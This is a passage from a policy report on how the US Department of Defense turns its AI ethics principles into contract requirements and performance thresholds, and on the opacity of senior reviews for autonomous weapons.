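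Standard clauses would make such omissions less likely. The Pathway ordered an "Acquisition Toolkit" with model language for solicitations, criteria for evaluating AI, and contract clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights. As of September 2025, more than three years later, the department was reportedly still developing it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already found that DoD needed department-wide guidance on buying AI. CDAO leaves each project to define its own measures and thresholds, on the reasonable ground that the project's staff know their field best. A project without an experienced buyer or tester therefore has no standard clause to copy and little help in writing one.

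GAO's main recommendation was that agencies systematically collect and share lessons from their AI purchases, including good contract clauses, and the Department of Defense agreed. This could help the munition's program if its contracting officer received Maven's new performance requirements, although any classified requirements could not go into a repository that civilian agencies use.

Some contracts have also restricted how the military may use a company's AI. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association reported that the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon took coercive action against it in February and March. Restrictions like Anthropic's limit where the department can use software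 but do not set how well it must work. Without such restrictions, more depends on the department's own requirements.

### Requirements for drones and aircraft

GAO's April study provides little evidence about uncrewed aircraft and munitions, since Cyclops is its only example of AI built into a combat vehicle. GAO's information on Cyclops is about price. One proposal would have charged about $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI licenses, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet, and the Army rejected it. The study quotes no recognition rate, error limit or other performance threshold from the 44 contracts and agreements.

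Weapon programs may still have such thresholds. A service can put a drone's range and price in a public solicitation and keep its recognition rate in a classified specification. Even a published figure may not come from the principles. If a solicitation required a drone to land within 60 seconds of losing its radio link, the engineers might have taken the rule from range safety practice older than the directive.

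Engineers can use a traceability matrix to check whether a program has written the principles into its requirements. The matrix is a table that lists each requirement beside the policy or user need it came from and the test that checks it. For the munition, one row could connect the governable principle to the 60-second timer and the trials in which testers cut the link. An empty space beside "equitable" would show reviewers that nobody had set an error limit for each manufacturer's radars.

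### What is known about senior reviews

Both senior reviews cover the principles, so they should produce better evidence, but little of it is public. Human Rights Watch (2023) recounts that the Pentagon said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, and that the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it. The process therefore seems to have produced no precedents for later programs in its first six years.

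Breaking Defense gave two possible explanations: either no proposed weapon combined enough autonomy with lethal force, or officials had waived the review for any that did. A lack of technology can't be the whole reason, because Israel's Harpy, which hunts for radars much as the example munition does, dates from the early 1990s.

Programs may also have stayed out of the category on purpose. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although an operator still decides whether to attack each target. A weapon that can attack only with an operator's consent is semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review. The restriction that keeps it exempt is easy to test: "The munition shall not dive on any target that the operator has not confirmed." If a software setting could remove the restriction, reviewers would have good reason to ask whether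 the weapon lacked an autonomous mode.

Almost no information has become public since 2019. In October 2023, an official told DefenseScoop that there was nothing to add about systems that had gone through the review or were still in it, and did not explicitly say why. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that lethal autonomous weapons were "not yet in widespread development". In July, Tan knew of no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, or of any official statement that it hadn't.

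The directive lets senior officials approve weapons one at a time and does not list the ones they have approved, so its text can't support Tan's conclusion that the military does not currently authorize such deployments. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether reviewers have ever refused a weapon, what error rate they have accepted, or whether a paragraph about the commander's role was enough to satisfy the clause on human judgment.

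Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the department published that the munition recognizes only 40% of radars that switch off, enemy radar crews would learn to switch off. But an enemy would learn very little from the number of reviews, refusals and waivers, or from the number of approved weapons that had a numerical threshold for each principle. The armed services committees, which are due a yearly report on approvals and deployments, could ask for those counts and publish them.
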